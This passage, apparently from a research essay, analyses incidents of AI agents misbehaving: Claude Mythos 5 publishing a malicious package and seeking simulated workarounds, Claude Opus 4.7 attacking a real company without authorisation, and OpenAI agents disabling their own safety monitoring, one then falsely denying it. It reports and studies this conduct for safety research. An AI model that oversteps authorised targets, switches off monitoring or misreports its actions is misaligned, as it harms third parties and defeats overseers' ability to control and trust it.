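Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package. Investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

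The investigators then edited the evidence the model saw and reran it from just before it committed to its plan. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way. If it had acted this way mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made more difference. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

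Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to recklessness in pursuing its assigned task. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond that task. It also couldn't find a single root cause in the model's training, so its account explains what the model did better than how the model came to act that way.

The same explanation doesn't fit every incident. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, so a warning to that effect would have given it no new information. But it assumed that it was allowed to attack the company, and it went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

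OpenAI has not fully explained two incidents from October. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team during a repair. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch them off. Another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, to match an example, and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation". *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the company as undecided about whether the agents followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

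These explanations could be tested by running the agent without the instruction not to send messages. An agent that had merely taken that instruction too far should then leave the alerts on, whereas one with a tendency to evade monitoring should sometimes find another reason to disable them. The false denial is harder to explain as overzealous obedience, though the agent may have been mistaken about what it had done. OpenAI is developing evaluations for a tendency to evade monitoring. It is also making monitoring harder to disable, which is a sensible precaution under either explanation.

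### Whether there is one goal to find

An investigator may look for a goal that an AI doesn't have. Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks whether failing AI systems will systematically pursue goals that nobody intended or take nonsensical actions that further no goal.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had a language model play a version of twenty questions in which it secretly chose something and answered yes or no as users tried to guess it. The model's implicit choice shifted from turn to turn unless its context stated what it had chosen.

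After three questions, such a model may not have chosen an answer yet. If so, an observer who gives three candidates a credence of 1/3 each is at best forecasting which one the model will end up with, because there is no fact yet about which one it chose. The outcome may depend on the questions still to come. The AI at the fork is simpler because it has a settled goal before anyone starts guessing.

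Inconsistent answers don't always show that an AI lacks a goal, since an AI with two equally good routes to its goal may take a different one each time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) therefore uses a judge to sort a model's repeated answers to a question into positions that contradict one another. Models that had received narrow retraining contradicted themselves most glaringly. Some of the inconsistency that earlier researchers reported in ordinary frontier models may instead reflect unclear questions or indifference between the answers.

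Researchers often plant objectives by narrow retraining, and a model that has learned a goal this way may be a poor guide to how consistently an AI would pursue one it acquired in ordinary training. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that larger models have more consistent preferences, but that the personas of current models still drift over long conversations and long stretches of independent work.

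Claude Mythos 5's behavior could change within a few steps even though its assigned task stayed the same. Anthropic reran the incident from points near the model's harmful actions and inserted a reminder that it was permitted to target only the systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and its next action.
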